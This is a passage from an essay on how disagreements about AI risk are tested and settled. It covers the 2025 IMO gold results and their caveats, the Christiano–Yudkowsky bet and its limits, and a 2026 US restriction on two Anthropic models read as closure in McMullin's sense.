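Other people disagreed about how much the medal showed. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that students who would not reliably win bronze might reach gold if their team leader gave them extra time or hints, or submitted only their best attempts. He added that nobody had controlled these conditions for the AI systems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replied that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of that help. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest could reveal little about new abilities because of bad luck with the problems. Five were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved.

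The more serious limitation is that the bet covered only a small part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote at the time that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is usually continuous, and that they had tried and failed to agree on a question that would test this. Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he named several things that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could collect, since he expected to be proved right shortly before everyone died. After the result, one reader admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

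Both men also thought AI was very dangerous. A win for Yudkowsky was some evidence that the danger would come sooner and more suddenly than Christiano expected, but it didn't test the views of a skeptic who rejects P2 or P3. The bet did show that two people in this dispute could name a result in advance, accept it and say what it had taught them. A similar bet between a worried person and a skeptic would be more informative, but the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration showed how hard it is to find a suitable question.

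### Closure without agreement

Governments can act before experts agree. In the panel's survey on risk, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed. The suspension didn't meet the question's terms because both models had already been released.

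Such decisions are closure in McMullin's sense. Officials can restrict a model without deciding who is right about catastrophe, because even a small chance of one may be reason enough. The order gives skeptics who obey it no new reason to change their minds. Abandonment is less likely, since each new model gives people another reason to argue. The linguists of Paris could put their question aside for decades partly because no new language-using species was going to appear and revive it.
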